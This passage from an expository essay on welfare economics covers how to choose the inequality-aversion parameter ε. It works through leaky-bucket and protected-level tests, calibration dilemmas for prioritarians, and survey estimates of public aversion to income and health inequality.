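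The productivity argument is the most persuasive of these, since it is hard to justify making people poorer because their investments have become more effective. The status version is much less persuasive. It in effect requires the later generation to consume √m times as much as the earlier one, and it's not clear why people who care about status would choose a square root.

Del Campo and colleagues apply the same results to a leaky transfer between a donor country and a recipient country, where the productivity argument is that both countries should gain when the leak shrinks. They also include a principle from Piacquadio (2017), in *A Fairness Justification of Utilitarianism*, that it is desirable to transfer goods from better-off to worse-off people with the same preferences. This principle implies only that ε is positive. Del Campo and colleagues found no clear upper bound on ε in the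 axiomatic work they reviewed. Strict equality of consumption would require an infinite value.

### The protected level

The leaky-bucket test measures how much loss an evaluator would accept to reduce an existing inequality. Fleurbaey and Zambrano instead start with equality and ask what would justify creating inequality. Ana and Ben have the same income, and Ben can become richer only if Ana becomes poorer. If there were no limit to how rich Ben could become, how far could an evaluator justify lowering Ana's income?

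Call their starting income y, and suppose first that ε is greater than 1. Each person contributes x^(1−ε)/(1−ε) to the score, which is a negative number that gets closer to zero as x grows. However rich Ben becomes, his term can never rise above zero. At the start the two terms add up to 2y^(1−ε)/(1−ε). For the score not to fall, Ana's term alone must be at least this large even if Ben's reaches zero. Setting the two equal gives the lowest level a that Ana can fall to:

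a^(1−ε) = 2y^(1−ε)

a = 2^(1/(1−ε)) × y

This is Ana's protected level. It is about 6 per cent of her starting income at ε = 1.25, 25 per cent at 1.5, 50 per cent at 2 and 71 per cent at 3.

If ε is 1 or less, Ben's term has no upper limit and Ana has no protection. At ε = 1, the evaluator ranks outcomes by the product of the two incomes, so Ana can fall to a hundredth of her income if Ben's rises a hundredfold. Below 1, a finite gain to Ben can justify taking everything Ana has. At ε = 0.5, for example, the score is twice the sum of the square roots of the incomes. Since the square root of 4y is twice the square root of y, the evaluator would take all of Ana's income if Ben ended up with a little more than four times his starting income.

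Fleurbaey and Zambrano call this kind of conclusion repugnant, and they note that applied work on inequality often uses values of 0.5 and 1. They think it "imperative" to choose an ε above 1 to avoid such conclusions. Even a value of 2 looks low to them, because it permits an evaluator to halve Ana's income.

The test also works with a limited gain, which is easier to picture than an unlimited one. If Ben's income can only rise tenfold, Ana's lowest acceptable income at ε = 2 is 53 per cent of her starting income instead of 50, so the tenfold gain justifies most of the loss that an unlimited gain would. At ε = 1, Ana's lowest acceptable income is 10 per cent of her starting income.

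An evaluator can also run the test backwards. If λ is the share of Ana's income that they insist on protecting, then

ε = 1 − ln 2 / ln λ

Protecting 80 per cent takes an ε of about 4.1, and protecting 90 per cent takes about 7.6.

The same formula works when the two people start at different levels if their equally distributed equivalent replaces y. For (10, 40) at ε = 2, the equivalent is 16 and the protected level is 8. The person at 10 can therefore lose at most a fifth of their income for the sake of the other, and the person at 40 at most four fifths.

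#### Does this test favour higher values?

Fleurbaey and Zambrano conjecture that people who think about Ana will choose higher values of ε than people who think about leaky buckets, for two reasons. One is loss aversion, the tendency to care more about losses than about gains of the same size. The leak in the bucket is a loss to society, which makes the transfer look bad and pushes ε down. In the protected-level test, Ana bears the loss, which pushes ε up. The other is confusion between small and large transfers. Someone who accepts proportional transfers of any size needs an ε of 2, but a researcher who applies the formula for small transfers will record only 1.

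They conclude that surveys should ask about protected levels as well as leaky buckets. This seems right, and their second reason simply corrects a mathematical error. But their first reason doesn't show that the higher answers are better. If loss aversion distorts people's answers about the bucket, it presumably also distorts their answers about Ana, in the opposite direction.

It also matters whether the levels measure income or wellbeing. If they measure income, part of Ana's protection can come from the fact that each extra dollar benefits Ben less. A utilitarian with η = 2 would protect half of Ana's income without giving any priority to the worse off. If the levels measure wellbeing, Ben becomes better off without limit, and his gain is harder to dismiss.

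#### Protecting the poor more

The isoelastic function protects the same share of everybody's income. Fleurbaey and Zambrano find it more appealing to protect a larger share for poorer people, and propose a function that does this:

W = sum of [ln(xᵢ/c)]^(1−ε) / (1−ε)

Here c is a minimum income that nobody may fall below. The formula is the same as applying the isoelastic function to logarithmic wellbeing with its zero at c. A prioritarian who uses the two-stage calculation described earlier therefore gets this extra protection automatically. Suppose c is $5,000 and ε is 2. If Ana and Ben both start on $10,000, the function protects $7,071 of Ana's income, or 71 per cent. If they both start on $40,000, it protects $14,142, or 35 per cent.

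The Kolm-Pollak form instead caps the loss at a fixed amount, (ln 2)/k, so poorer people can lose a larger share of what they have, and anyone who starts at or below that amount can lose everything. This matters less for health, where levels are rarely so low. With the k of 0.162 per year used earlier, someone with 68 healthy years can lose at most 4.3 of them to benefit another person, compared with 4.6 under the isoelastic form at ε = 11.

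### Calibration dilemmas

The tests so far involve large gaps, or gains that create them. Nebel and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibration Dilemmas in the Ethics of Distribution*, begin with two people who are almost equally well off. They suggest thinking of a unit of wellbeing as a year of very happy life. Ann and Bob could both have 50 units, or Ann could have 49.1 and Bob 51. The second option's total is only 0.1 units larger. It seems reasonable to prefer (50, 50) to (49.1, 51).

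This preference implies little about larger stakes unless we know more about the evaluator's function. But suppose the evaluator prefers (w, w) to (w − 0.9, w + 1) at every level w. Nebel and Stefánsson prove that any prioritarian with these preferences must also refuse to let one person lose 8 units, no matter how much another person would gain.

The proof adapts a result about risk by the economist Matthew Rabin. It goes as follows.

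1. The evaluator won't lower Ann by 0.9 to raise Bob by 1. So the unit just above w must add less to the score than the 0.9 of a unit just below w.
2. The function is concave, so wellbeing at lower levels counts for at least as much as wellbeing at higher levels. The 0.9 of a unit just below w is the top part of the whole unit below w. It therefore adds at most 0.9 times as much as that whole unit.
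3. Putting these together, each unit adds less than 0.9 times as much as the unit before it.
4. Let the unit just below w add 1 to the score. The units above w then add less than 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on. Even if this continues forever, the total is less than 9.
5. In the other direction, the values grow. Going down from w, the units count for 1, more than 1.11, more than 1.23 and so on. The first seven add up to more than 9.8.

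So if Ann loses seven units, no gain to Bob can raise the score enough to make up for it. The same is true of a population in which half the people lose and half gain.

A weaker preference for equality leads to the same problem at larger losses. An evaluator who would always choose (w, w) over (w − 0.99, w + 1) gives up only a hundredth of a unit for equality, but must still refuse to let one person lose 75 units, however much another would gain.

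A prioritarian might reply that people who are extremely well off don't need priority, so the small preference needn't hold at every level. Nebel and Stefánsson therefore consider an evaluator who prefers (w, w) to (w − 0.9, w + 1) only for levels up to 100. The gains this evaluator must reject are no longer infinite, but they are still large. If everyone is at 75, the evaluator must refuse to let half of them fall to 55 even if the other half would gain 902.

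#### The version without units

Another reply is that wellbeing has no natural unit, so we shouldn't trust our sense that 0.9 is small or that 902 is large. Nebel and Stefánsson answer with a version that uses only percentages. This version assumes that the ranking doesn't depend on the unit of wellbeing, which is true for the isoelastic function.

Suppose that, at some level of wellbeing, the evaluator would rather have two people equal than have one 0.5 per cent worse off and the other 1 per cent better off. Because the ranking doesn't depend on scale, the evaluator must have the same preference at every other level. By much the same argument as before, with percentages in place of units, the evaluator must then refuse to let half the population become 2 per cent worse off, however much wellbeing the other half would have.

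This version is more serious for anyone who uses the isoelastic function, because it requires only one preference at one level. It also applies to the original example.

#### What the preference implies for ε

In the isoelastic form, preferring (50, 50) to (49.1, 51) requires an ε of just over 5.5. A standard approximation shows where this number comes from. When two people's levels are close together,

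equally distributed equivalent ≈ mean − ε × variance / (2 × mean)

The mean of (49.1, 51) is 50.05 and the variance is 0.95², or about 0.90. For the equivalent to be below 50, the amount subtracted from the mean, ε × 0.90/100.1, has to exceed 0.05. That amount is only about 0.009 × ε, so ε has to exceed about 5.55. The required ε is very large because the two levels are nearly equal and their variance is therefore small.

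The protected level at that value is 2^(−1/4.55), or about 86 per cent. An evaluator who prefers (50, 50) to (49.1, 51) therefore can't let either person fall below about 43, however much the other would gain. If the same ε applied to income, this evaluator would take about $7,600 from one person to give a dollar to someone with a fifth of that person's income.

The percentage example requires a far higher ε. An evaluator who prefers equality to a 0.5 per cent loss for one person and a 1 per cent gain for the other needs an ε of about 96. At that value, no gain to one person, however large, can justify leaving the other with less than 99 per cent of their starting level. Yet the preference doesn't look extreme. Plenty of people might choose $100,000 each over $99,500 for one person and $101,000 for the other. An evaluator who uses an ε of 1, 2 or 3 for income has to choose the unequal option.

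Nebel and Stefánsson make a related point against utilitarians who object to unequal wealth on the grounds that money benefits the rich less. Suppose such a utilitarian would reject a $500 loss to one person in return for a $1,000 gain to another whenever both start with the same wealth, up to $100,000. They would then have to prefer two people having $75,000 each to one having $67,000 and the other $17 trillion. The problem therefore applies equally to choosing η.

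#### How to respond

An evaluator could accept the extreme conclusions and say that priority for the worse off is more demanding than it first appears. Nebel and Stefánsson find this position unstable. Most prioritarians reject leximin because it lets a tiny benefit to the worst off outweigh enormous benefits to everyone else. If they would refuse unlimited gains to prevent a loss of 2 per cent, it isn't obvious why they should still reject leximin.

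They could instead give up the aversion to small inequalities and accept (49.1, 51), as moderate values of ε imply. At ε = 2, if two people are both at 50, an evaluator will let one lose up to 0.96 of a unit so that the other can gain 1. Equality between people this close together is worth only about 0.04 of a unit, less than half of what the preference for (50, 50) requires.

Nebel and Stefánsson think this reply leads towards utilitarianism. In their view, if it is reasonable to give any priority to the worse off, it should be reasonable to give up a tenth of a unit for equality. If that sacrifice isn't reasonable, they think the utilitarian rule is probably right.

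This last step doesn't follow. At ε = 2, someone at 10 gets 16 times the weight of someone at 40, but the person at 49.1 gets only 1.08 times the weight of the person at 51. It is consistent, and fairly plausible, to be nearly utilitarian about people who are nearly equal and to give strong priority when the gap is wide. The dilemma does show that an evaluator shouldn't choose ε by consulting their feelings about small gaps.

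One more option is to give up the prioritarian form. One alternative ranks everyone from best off to worst off and weights each person by their position. This avoids the dilemma for two people, since rejecting a loss of 0.5 and a gain of 1 implies only that losses count at least twice as much as gains. But it leads to another dilemma in large populations. Suppose that in a population of 10,000, for each pair of neighbours in the ranking, there is at least one case where the evaluator prefers equality to a loss of 0.9 for one and a gain of 1 for the other. The evaluator must then refuse to let half the population lose 2 units even if the other half gains more than 10^229. Nebel and Stefánsson hope somebody will find a better theory, but they are not optimistic.

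A sceptic might object that these tests rely too much on intuitions about amounts of wellbeing. Perhaps people can't grasp the enormous gains in these examples, or dislike small inequalities only because they associate them with the large ones they see around them. Nebel and Stefánsson accept that this could be partly true. But Parfit advised us to use our judgement, and if judgements about such trade-offs are worthless, an evaluator has no basis for choosing one degree of priority over another.

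### When the tests disagree

A value that looks sensible in one test can look terrible in another. For example, Okun would accept a leak of up to 60 per cent from the bucket, which sounds moderate, perhaps even generous, and implies an ε of 0.43. But if two families had $20,000 each, an evaluator using that value would take all of one family's income to raise the other's to a little over $68,000. It is hard to believe that Okun, or anyone else who accepts a 60 per cent leak, would agree to this.

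| ε | Dollars taken from someone five times richer to deliver one | Share of starting level protected | Loss from 50 that justifies a one-unit gain to another person at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | none | up to 0.99 |
| 1 | 5 | none | up to 0.98 |
| 2 | 25 | 50% | up to 0.96 |
| 3 | 125 | 71% | up to 0.94 |
| 5.55 | about 7,600 | 86% | up to 0.90 |

An ε of 1 sets $5 as the most one should take to deliver a dollar, but it gives Ana no protection. Raising ε to 3 ensures that she keeps at least 71 per cent of her income, but it also means accepting a loss of up to $125 to deliver a dollar. No row of the table combines the $5 limit with the 71 per cent minimum. Survey respondents' answers likewise imply very different values of ε depending on the question.

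The tests give different results because they depend on different parts of the same curve. The leaky bucket compares the slope at two fixed points, the protected level depends on how the curve flattens at very high incomes, and the small preference between 49.1 and 51 depends on how sharply the curve bends at one point. A single ε determines all three. An evaluator whose firm judgements don't all fit one value of ε has to revise a judgement or use a different function, such as the one that protects more of a poorer person's income.

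If they keep the isoelastic function, it makes sense to give most weight to the test that resembles the decision they face. A modest tax credit funded by people with five times the recipients' income is close to Okun's case. A dam that would flood a few families' farms to supply a city with cheap power is closer to Ana's.

But the dam would benefit many people, and Ana's protection weakens as more people gain. Fleurbaey and Zambrano show that when two others' incomes can rise without limit, the protected share is 3^(1/(1−ε)), or a third at ε = 2. By the same reasoning, it is (n+1)^(1/(1−ε)) against n others. At ε = 3, the protected share is 71 per cent against one person, 10 per cent against 99 and 1 per cent against 9,999. No finite ε guarantees the farmers any fixed share of their income if enough other people stand to gain.

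## Asking the public about income inequality

Evaluators who don't want to rely on their own answers to these tests can ask other people. Economists have mostly done this in two ways. Some ask about a leaky bucket and make the leak bigger until respondents refuse the transfer. Others ask respondents to choose between two societies, one with a higher average income and the other with less inequality. Leaky-bucket surveys usually give an ε well below 1, while choices between societies tend to give one above 2. This difference appears even when the same people answer both questions.

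### Turning an answer into a value of ε

In *Preferences for Equality in Environmental Outcomes*, Cropper, Krupnick and Raich (2016) report a leaky-bucket question they put to 913 Americans over the internet in August 2015. They showed respondents the incomes of the top and bottom 40 per cent of US households and asked whether they would take $1,000 from each household in the top group to give $1,000 to each household in the bottom group. Respondents who agreed saw the same transfer with only $750 reaching each household in the bottom group, then $500, $250 and $100, until they refused.

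Suppose a respondent accepts the transfer when $500 arrives and refuses it when $250 arrives. The largest loss she will tolerate is somewhere between 50 and 75 per cent. Cropper and colleagues take the midpoint, 62.5 per cent, so that $375 of every $1,000 has to arrive. Their figures imply that the top group has about 6.4 times the income of the bottom group. Solving the leaky-bucket formula for ε gives

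ε = ln(share that must arrive) / ln(p/r) = ln 0.375 / ln(1/6.4) ≈ 0.53

Her answers show only that her ε is between 0.37 and 0.75, so reporting the midpoint makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

About 41 per cent of respondents refused even the transfer with no leak, while 16 per cent still accepted when only $100 arrived. On average, respondents tolerated a loss of 32 per cent, which corresponds to an ε of 0.21. At that value, an extra dollar for the poorer group counts only about 1.5 times as much as one for the richer group.

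Students in Australia and Israel had given similar answers in an earlier survey. Amiel, Creedy and Hurn (1999), in *Measuring Attitudes Towards Inequality*, found inequality-aversion values far below those that economists typically use to measure inequality or design taxes. Cropper and colleagues give the students' mean as 0.25 and the medians as between 0.10 and 0.22.

The American answers varied widely with political views. Respondents who called themselves extremely liberal tolerated an average loss of 54.5 per cent, compared with 10.1 per cent among the extremely conservative. These averages convert to values of about 0.42 and 0.06, so even the most liberal group's value was well below 1. The sample contained 443 liberals and only 260 conservatives, so a more balanced one would probably have produced a lower average.

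### Choosing between societies

In *Are People Inequality‐Averse, or Just Risk‐Averse?*, Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson‐Stenman (2005) had people choose between imagined societies and between lotteries. They found that median relative risk aversion was between 2 and 3. Economists often interpret such an estimate as ε. Someone who chooses a society without knowing her place in it is in effect choosing a lottery over its incomes. If she maximizes expected utility and her utility function is isoelastic, she will rank the societies in the same order as an evaluator whose ε equals her relative risk aversion.

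In *Leaky Bucket in the Real World*, Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2007) put both kinds of question to the same people. This ruled out differences between the people in the two studies as the explanation for the gap between 0.2 and 2. They mailed a questionnaire to a random sample of 3,000 Finns in 2006, and 45 per cent replied.

In their leaky-bucket question, Pirttilä and Uusitalo proposed a tax rise for people with more than €3,300 a month after tax, to benefit people with less than €800. They explained that some money would be lost because high earners might work less and because administration is expensive. They showed each respondent only one size of leak, chosen at random from four that they had calculated using an ε of 0.5, 1, 2 or 3.

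The other question described two possible outcomes of national wage negotiations. In one, which resembled the actual Finnish wage distribution, a low earner gets €1,570 a month, an average earner €2,340 and a high earner €3,480. In the other, the average earner gets €2,580 but wages are more unequal, by an amount that again depended on ε. In the version for ε = 1, the low earner gets €1,280 and the high earner €5,190.

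| ε behind the question | Euros reaching the poor out of every 100 | Support the transfer | Oppose the transfer | Prefer the more equal wages | Prefer the higher, less equal wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 30% | 36% | 72% | 8% |
| 1 | 25 | 29% | 37% | 66% | 9% |
| 2 | 6 | 23% | 46% | 61% | 13% |
| 3 | 1.50 | 24% | 44% | 58% | 19% |

The remaining respondents couldn't say. Among those with an opinion, most opposed the transfer even when half the money would reach the recipients, so Pirttilä and Uusitalo put the median ε below 0.5. But a majority chose the more equal wages in every version of the wage question, from which Pirttilä and Uusitalo inferred a median ε above 3.

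The gap is a little wider than this because the formula for the wage question understates the rise in the mean wage. It assumes a rise of 10 per cent, but €2,340 and €2,580 are medians, and widening the spread around a median raises the mean further. In the version for ε = 1, the mean rises by more than 20 per cent. For the wages that respondents saw, someone would be indifferent at a value of ε about one higher than the label in each version, or roughly 1.5, 2, 3 and 4. The wage answers therefore put the median ε near 4 or above.

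#### Why the two answers differ

Pirttilä and Uusitalo offer several explanations. The leak is obvious in the transfer question, but in the wage question respondents have to work out how much income the country loses. People may also favour fair pay but dislike giving money to people who don't work. Of the 505 respondents who opposed the transfer, 63 per cent still chose the more equal wages. Respondents who thought poor people were to blame for their own poverty were more likely to oppose the transfer, but this belief had no significant effect on their choice of wages.

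The mention of taxes can't be the main reason for the low values. Cropper and colleagues left taxes out of their final question because people in their focus groups didn't fixate on the leak as long as nobody mentioned how the money would be moved. Yet the American answers were about as low as the Finnish ones. The visible leak is a more plausible reason.

The table shows that the size of the leak mattered surprisingly little. When the amount reaching the poor fell from €50 to €1.50, support for the transfer fell by only six percentage points. If the answers measured ε, almost a quarter of Finns would have a value above 3, about 6 per cent would be between 0.5 and 3, and nearly everyone else would be below 0.5 or undecided. Most respondents were probably for or against the policy and didn't think much about the leak.

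The wage answers have a similar problem. In the last version, the low earner loses just €30 a month under the less equal option, while the average earner gains €240 and the high earner €860. Only 19 per cent chose that option. The other respondents may have a very high ε, but some may just have preferred the option that sounded fairer.

Answers to both questions still predicted what respondents thought about tax progression and most kinds of benefits, in many cases even after Pirttilä and Uusitalo controlled for political views, so they were not random. The wage question predicted these opinions somewhat more reliably. A question can correctly sort people into more and less egalitarian while giving a poor estimate of how egalitarian any of them are.

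### Self-interest and risk

The inequality-aversion parameter is supposed to describe an impartial evaluator, but respondents know whether they are rich or poor. In Finland, 40 per cent of the people who would have received the transfer supported it, compared with 10 per cent of those who would have paid for it. But respondents' choices in the wage question did not depend significantly on how the options would affect their own pay, which counts in favour of that question even if one doubts the estimates it produces.

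In *Risk, Inequality Aversion and Biases Born of Social Position*, Beckman, Formby and colleagues (2004) tested how position affects leaky-bucket choices by comparing subjects who knew their positions with subjects behind a "veil of ignorance", who didn't. Those who knew their positions paid little attention to inefficiency and disliked gains that went to other people, whether those people were richer or poorer. Richer American men were the least likely to support a leaky transfer that reduced inequality.

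Researchers often deal with this by hiding the respondent's position. For *Specific Egalitarianism?*, Costa-Font and Cowell (2024) surveyed about 2,000 people in England in each of 2016 and 2017, asking them to choose a society for an imaginary grandchild without knowing the grandchild's place in it. One society had incomes from £20,000 to £100,000, averaging £60,000, and one of the alternatives had incomes from £30,000 to £70,000, averaging £50,000.

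A grandparent who picks the second society may care about equality, or may only want to keep the grandchild out of poverty. Costa-Font and Cowell found that attitudes to risk were among the main predictors of the answers. As Voorhoeve's two gambles showed, a risk someone would accept for their own benefit may be wrong to impose on one person for the sake of another. An estimate that mostly reflects risk aversion is therefore weak evidence about how much priority the worse off should have.

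Carlsson and colleagues tried to estimate people's aversion to risk and their aversion to inequality separately. Most of their subjects were willing to pay something to live in a more equal society, beyond what their aversion to risk would explain. This is evidence that people care about equality itself, but the median of between 2 and 3 measures only their aversion to risk.

Beckman and colleagues, however, conclude that treating inequality aversion as risk aversion does not lead to serious error. Their subjects made only slightly riskier choices when the uncertainty was purely individual than when they were behind the veil. But the similarity could also arise because people behind a veil think mainly about what might happen to themselves. Cropper and colleagues' results also cast doubt on equating the two. They asked the same Americans to choose between a guaranteed sum and a coin flip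 for $10 or $90, and the average answer implied a relative risk aversion of 0.61. This is about three times the ε of 0.21 from the leaky bucket, in which nobody's position was uncertain.

### Answers that the isoelastic function doesn't fit

Researchers can convert any answer to a leaky-bucket question into a number, even if the respondent wasn't thinking about the trade-off that ε describes. Seidl (2003) raised this kind of objection to Amiel and colleagues' survey in *Measuring Inequality Attitudes by Defective Leaky Buckets*. He argued that its design didn't let the students perceive inequality the way the fitted functions measure it, and that it forced them to answer as if they liked inequality.

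Seidl then ran leaky-bucket experiments with two colleagues, reported in *Leaky bucket Paradoxes in income inequality perceptions* (Camacho Cuena, Neugebauer and Seidl, 2004). At most a third of their subjects sometimes behaved as theory predicts. The others seemed to follow a rule of compensation. They thought that if one person lost income, the other person involved should lose some too, so that inequality would stay the same. Someone who reasons this way isn't deciding how large a gain to one person would justify a loss to another, so no ε can be recovered from her answer.

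The later surveys avoid some of these difficulties. Pirttilä and Uusitalo, and Cropper and colleagues, asked yes-or-no questions about income groups in the respondents' own countries, which people can answer without thinking of an inequality index. They still got low values. Seidl's objections may well be right about the 1999 survey, but they probably don't explain why leaky-bucket questions produce such low estimates.

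#### Weights that depend on rank

Amiel and colleagues also fitted a function based on the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, which generally matched the students' answers better than functions with a constant ε. The Gini-based function belongs to the family mentioned earlier that weights people by their position. With five people, the weights from poorest to richest are proportional to 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. An extra unit for the poorest person counts nine times as much as one for the richest, whether the richest has twice as much or a hundred times as much.

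This matters for anyone who borrows a value of ε. Suppose a respondent uses these rank weights and a researcher asks her about the poorest and richest of the five. If their incomes are 2 and 18, the researcher will calculate ε = ln 9/ln 9 = 1. If their incomes are 6 and 18, the researcher will calculate ε = ln 9/ln 3 = 2. The estimate doubles because the ratio between the two incomes is smaller, even though the respondent's views haven't changed.

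Aymeric and Magdalou (2024) tested both kinds of function on 1,028 people in France. They showed each participant pairs of income distributions for five people and asked which distribution in each pair was less unequal. In one pair, the incomes were 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 before a transfer and 2, 7, 10, 13 and 18 after it. The second distribution scores higher for every positive ε, because a richer person has given one unit to a poorer one and no income was lost in the transfer.

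Respondents agreed in only 38 per cent of answers that transfers like this reduced inequality. They were neutral in another 42 per cent, and in 20 per cent they picked the distribution before the transfer as the less unequal one. Acceptance was highest, at 45 per cent, for transfers from the richest person to the poorest, and lowest, at 32 per cent, for transfers that involved neither of them, as in the example. Aymeric and Magdalou explain the low acceptance by pointing out that such a transfer leaves the poorest person further behind the second poorest and the richest further ahead of the second richest.

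Many respondents seem to have found the task confusing. Aymeric and Magdalou included test questions in which everybody had the same income in one of the two distributions. Only 448 people correctly identified the equal distribution as the less unequal one every time. Among them, acceptance of the transfers rose to 52 per cent, but stayed below 40 per cent for transfers that involved neither the richest nor the poorest.

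A more flexible version of the Gini-based function fitted the answers of 70 per cent of these people better than the isoelastic function did. Its median weights were also close to the ordinary Gini weights under every estimation method, while the median parameter of the isoelastic function changed with the method.

This is a problem for the isoelastic function as a description of how people perceive inequality, but less clearly a problem for prioritarians, because Aymeric and Magdalou asked which distribution was less unequal, and a prioritarian wants to know which is better. Someone could think that moving a unit from the person at 14 to the person at 6 leaves inequality about the same and still approve of it because the recipient needs the money more. Rank weights also have the drawback that a person's weight can change when somebody else overtakes them, so the ranking of two policies can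 depend on the incomes of people whom neither policy affects.

### What to check before using a survey's number

Analysts should first check what respondents in a survey were comparing. Venmans and Groom (2021), in *Social Discounting, Inequality Aversion, and the Environment*, asked 363 people about inequalities in environmental quality, such as clean air and forests. Average inequality aversion was 2.9 for inequalities between people alive at the same time. For inequalities over time, it was 2.0 if the environment was getting worse and 1.4 if it was improving. The 2.9 could easily be mistaken for a high estimate of aversion to income inequality.

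At best, income surveys measure an exponent on income that combines priority for the worse off with the elasticity of marginal utility, so their estimates can't be used as ε for wellbeing. Venmans and Groom point out that their own estimates can't separate the two either.

The inequality-aversion parameter that a survey reports may not be ε. Costa-Font and Cowell report how much income a person would give up for a given percentage reduction in the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Someone who is indifferent between their two societies with average incomes of £60,000 and £50,000 scores 0.36 on this measure. Under the isoelastic function, the same indifference implies an ε of about 2.7, if incomes are spread evenly across each society's range, as they assume. Their average estimate for income inequality, which they give as about 0.8 in the abstract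 and 0.8 to 1.5 in the introduction, therefore doesn't support an ε of 0.8.

The answer options limited the values of ε that the survey could measure. The largest leak Cropper and colleagues offered was 90 per cent, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.24. They assigned 1.62 to everyone who accepted that leak, but some of those respondents might have had an ε of 3 or 10. They assigned zero to people who refused a transfer with no leak, although an evaluator with an ε of zero would be indifferent to it.

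The estimate can depend as much on how the answers are averaged as on the answers themselves. Cropper and colleagues' median respondent had an ε of 0.07. Cropper and colleagues got 0.21 by averaging the losses respondents would tolerate and converting that average to ε. Converting each answer to ε before averaging gives about 0.41, because the few people who would tolerate very large losses then count for more. An average can also be far from almost every respondent's view. In Costa-Font and Cowell's 2017 survey, the most common estimates for income on their measure were 5.18 and −4.83, so many respondents appeared either strongly averse to inequality or strongly in favour of it.

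Survey results may also go out of date. Asaria, Costa-Font and Cowell (2023) found that aversion to income inequality in the United Kingdom rose significantly between 2016 and 2020.

If a number passes these checks, the analyst still has to ask whether the survey question resembles the policy. Pirttilä and Uusitalo think society probably needs different values of ε in different situations. Their wage question is a reasonable guide to what Finns think about a national pay agreement. But an analyst who used its ε of 3 to evaluate a tax-funded benefit would approve transfers in which 98 per cent of the money leaks away, even though most of the same respondents with an opinion had rejected a 50 per cent leak.

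## Asking the public about health and life satisfaction

Since ε for income can't be carried over to health or wellbeing, researchers have also asked the public about these directly. A survey about health in England produced a median ε of 10.95, while a recent British survey about life satisfaction produced 0.48. Most of this difference arises because the two scales have very different ranges, so it doesn't show that the public is some twenty times more averse to inequality in health than in life satisfaction. The health value gives the worst-off group about 7 times the weight of the best-off group, and the life satisfaction value gives it about twice the weight.

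### Trading total health against the gap between rich and poor

Most of the health surveys use a questionnaire called the benefit trade-off. Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, used it in an online survey of the public. They told respondents that the richest fifth of people in England could expect 74 years in full health and the poorest fifth 62. Respondents then chose between two government programmes seven times. Programme A always gave the rich seven extra years and the poor three. Programme B always gave the rich three extra years, but its gain for the poor fell by one year with each choice, from eight years to two.

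The point at which someone switches from B to A shows how much total health they would give up for a smaller gap. The two programmes add the same total health when B gives the poor seven years, so a person who cares only about the total switches there. If B gives the poor only three years, the poor do no better than under A and the rich do worse, so an evaluator with an isoelastic function would choose A, however high their ε.

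The median respondent chose B when it gave the poor four extra years, but chose A when B gave them three. Robson and colleagues assumed that this person would be indifferent halfway, at 3.5 years. Healthy life would then be 65 years for the poor and 81 for the rich under A, and 65.5 and 77 under B. These distributions are equally good at ε = 10.95. At the starting levels, this gives the poor a relative weight of (74/62)^10.95, or 6.95.

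The figure is much less precise than it looks. Someone indifferent at four years would have an ε of about 7.4 and a relative weight of 3.7. As the point of indifference approaches three years, ε grows without limit, so the median answer shows only that the weight is above 3.7. A weight of 6.95 is also the highest finite weight the questionnaire can record.

Of the 244 people whose answers Robson and colleagues could use, 51 per cent (after weighting to match the population) gave answers that fit a positive, finite ε. Only 3 per cent maximized total health. Another 16 per cent favoured the rich, and 27 per cent kept choosing B even when it made the rich worse off without helping the poor. No value of ε describes this last group, because the isoelastic function always rises when one person gains and nobody loses.

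#### American answers

Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026), in *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, used nearly the same questionnaire in March 2023. Their starting levels, 58 and 72 healthy years, were informed guesses because no direct figures existed. The median respondent again switched between four years and three. With the American starting levels, this gives an ε of 9.1 and a weight of 7.2.

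This median is weak evidence of what a typical American thinks. Only 440 of the 965 respondents gave answers consistent enough to use. Of those, 132 chose A every time and 154 chose B every time, so almost two thirds never switched. Just 91 gave answers that fit a positive, finite ε, and the median happens to fall among them.

Some respondents may have clicked the same button seven times to finish quickly. The median ε fell to 6.2 (a weight of 3.8) among people who spent at least ten minutes on the questionnaire, excluding its three-minute video, and to 4.5 (a weight of 2.6) among those who spent at least fifteen. Only 104 people took that long, and they may differ from the rest in other ways, but the lower estimates among people who took more time are a concern.

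In another American survey, *Health Inequality Aversion in the United States*, Slejko, Ricci and colleagues found a median ε of 12.12 and a weight of 6.7. According to Shimamoto and colleagues, this survey screened respondents much more strictly and did not find the same split between extremes. Its result suggests that the median weight of about 7 doesn't come only from careless answers.

### A steady weight and an unsteady ε

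The two American surveys also show why it is risky to compare values of ε directly. The survey with the higher ε has the lower weight, which can happen because a given weight implies a higher ε when the two groups' levels are closer together.

An earlier survey in York asked 130 people about two social classes with life expectancies of 73 and 78, and produced an ε of 28.9, much higher than Robson and colleagues' estimate. The York survey's smaller gap in life expectancy is enough to explain the difference, because at 73 and 78 years an ε of 28.9 gives a weight of only 6.8, almost the same as theirs. Robson and colleagues instead suggest that the York estimate is higher because the interviews took place face to face, offered half-year steps and didn't include a video that encouraged people to think slowly.

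If people give the worse-off group about seven times the weight whether the gap is five years or fourteen, ε mostly reflects the gap the researchers chose. Shimamoto and colleagues warn that respondents may be fairly insensitive to the size of the gap. An analyst who applies the York survey's ε of 28.9 to groups with 62 and 74 healthy years will get a weight of 166. When the gap differs from the one in the survey, it makes sense to run the analysis twice, once with the survey's ε and once with its weight.

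### Studies that found little or no aversion

Not every method gives a weight near 7. *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health* (McNamara, Holmes and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 15 UK studies. Eight found that people were averse to inequality in lifetime health, five had mixed results and two found no aversion.

One of the two asked 144 people in Leicester about a poor person with a life expectancy of 70 and a rich person with a life expectancy of 85 who needed the same treatment. Only 8 per cent would give the poor person priority, and the rest would treat the two equally. They may have been thinking about equal rights to health care, which is compatible with believing that a healthy year does more good if it goes to the poor person. The other was a choice experiment, in which a health gain for someone who would die at 60 got 0.94 times the weight of the same gain for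 someone who would die at 80. (The review lists both results as an implied ε of 1, but equal weights correspond to an ε of 0.)

#### Naming the groups

Aversion was generally stronger in studies that named the groups by wealth or social class. When the labels were neutral, respondents in two studies gave a person who would die at 60 a weight of only 1.37 or 1.55 relative to one who would die at 80, and a third study found weights of 3.1 and 3.5 for other gaps. The York respondents, who compared unskilled workers with professionals, gave a weight of at least 6.8 for a gap of just five years.

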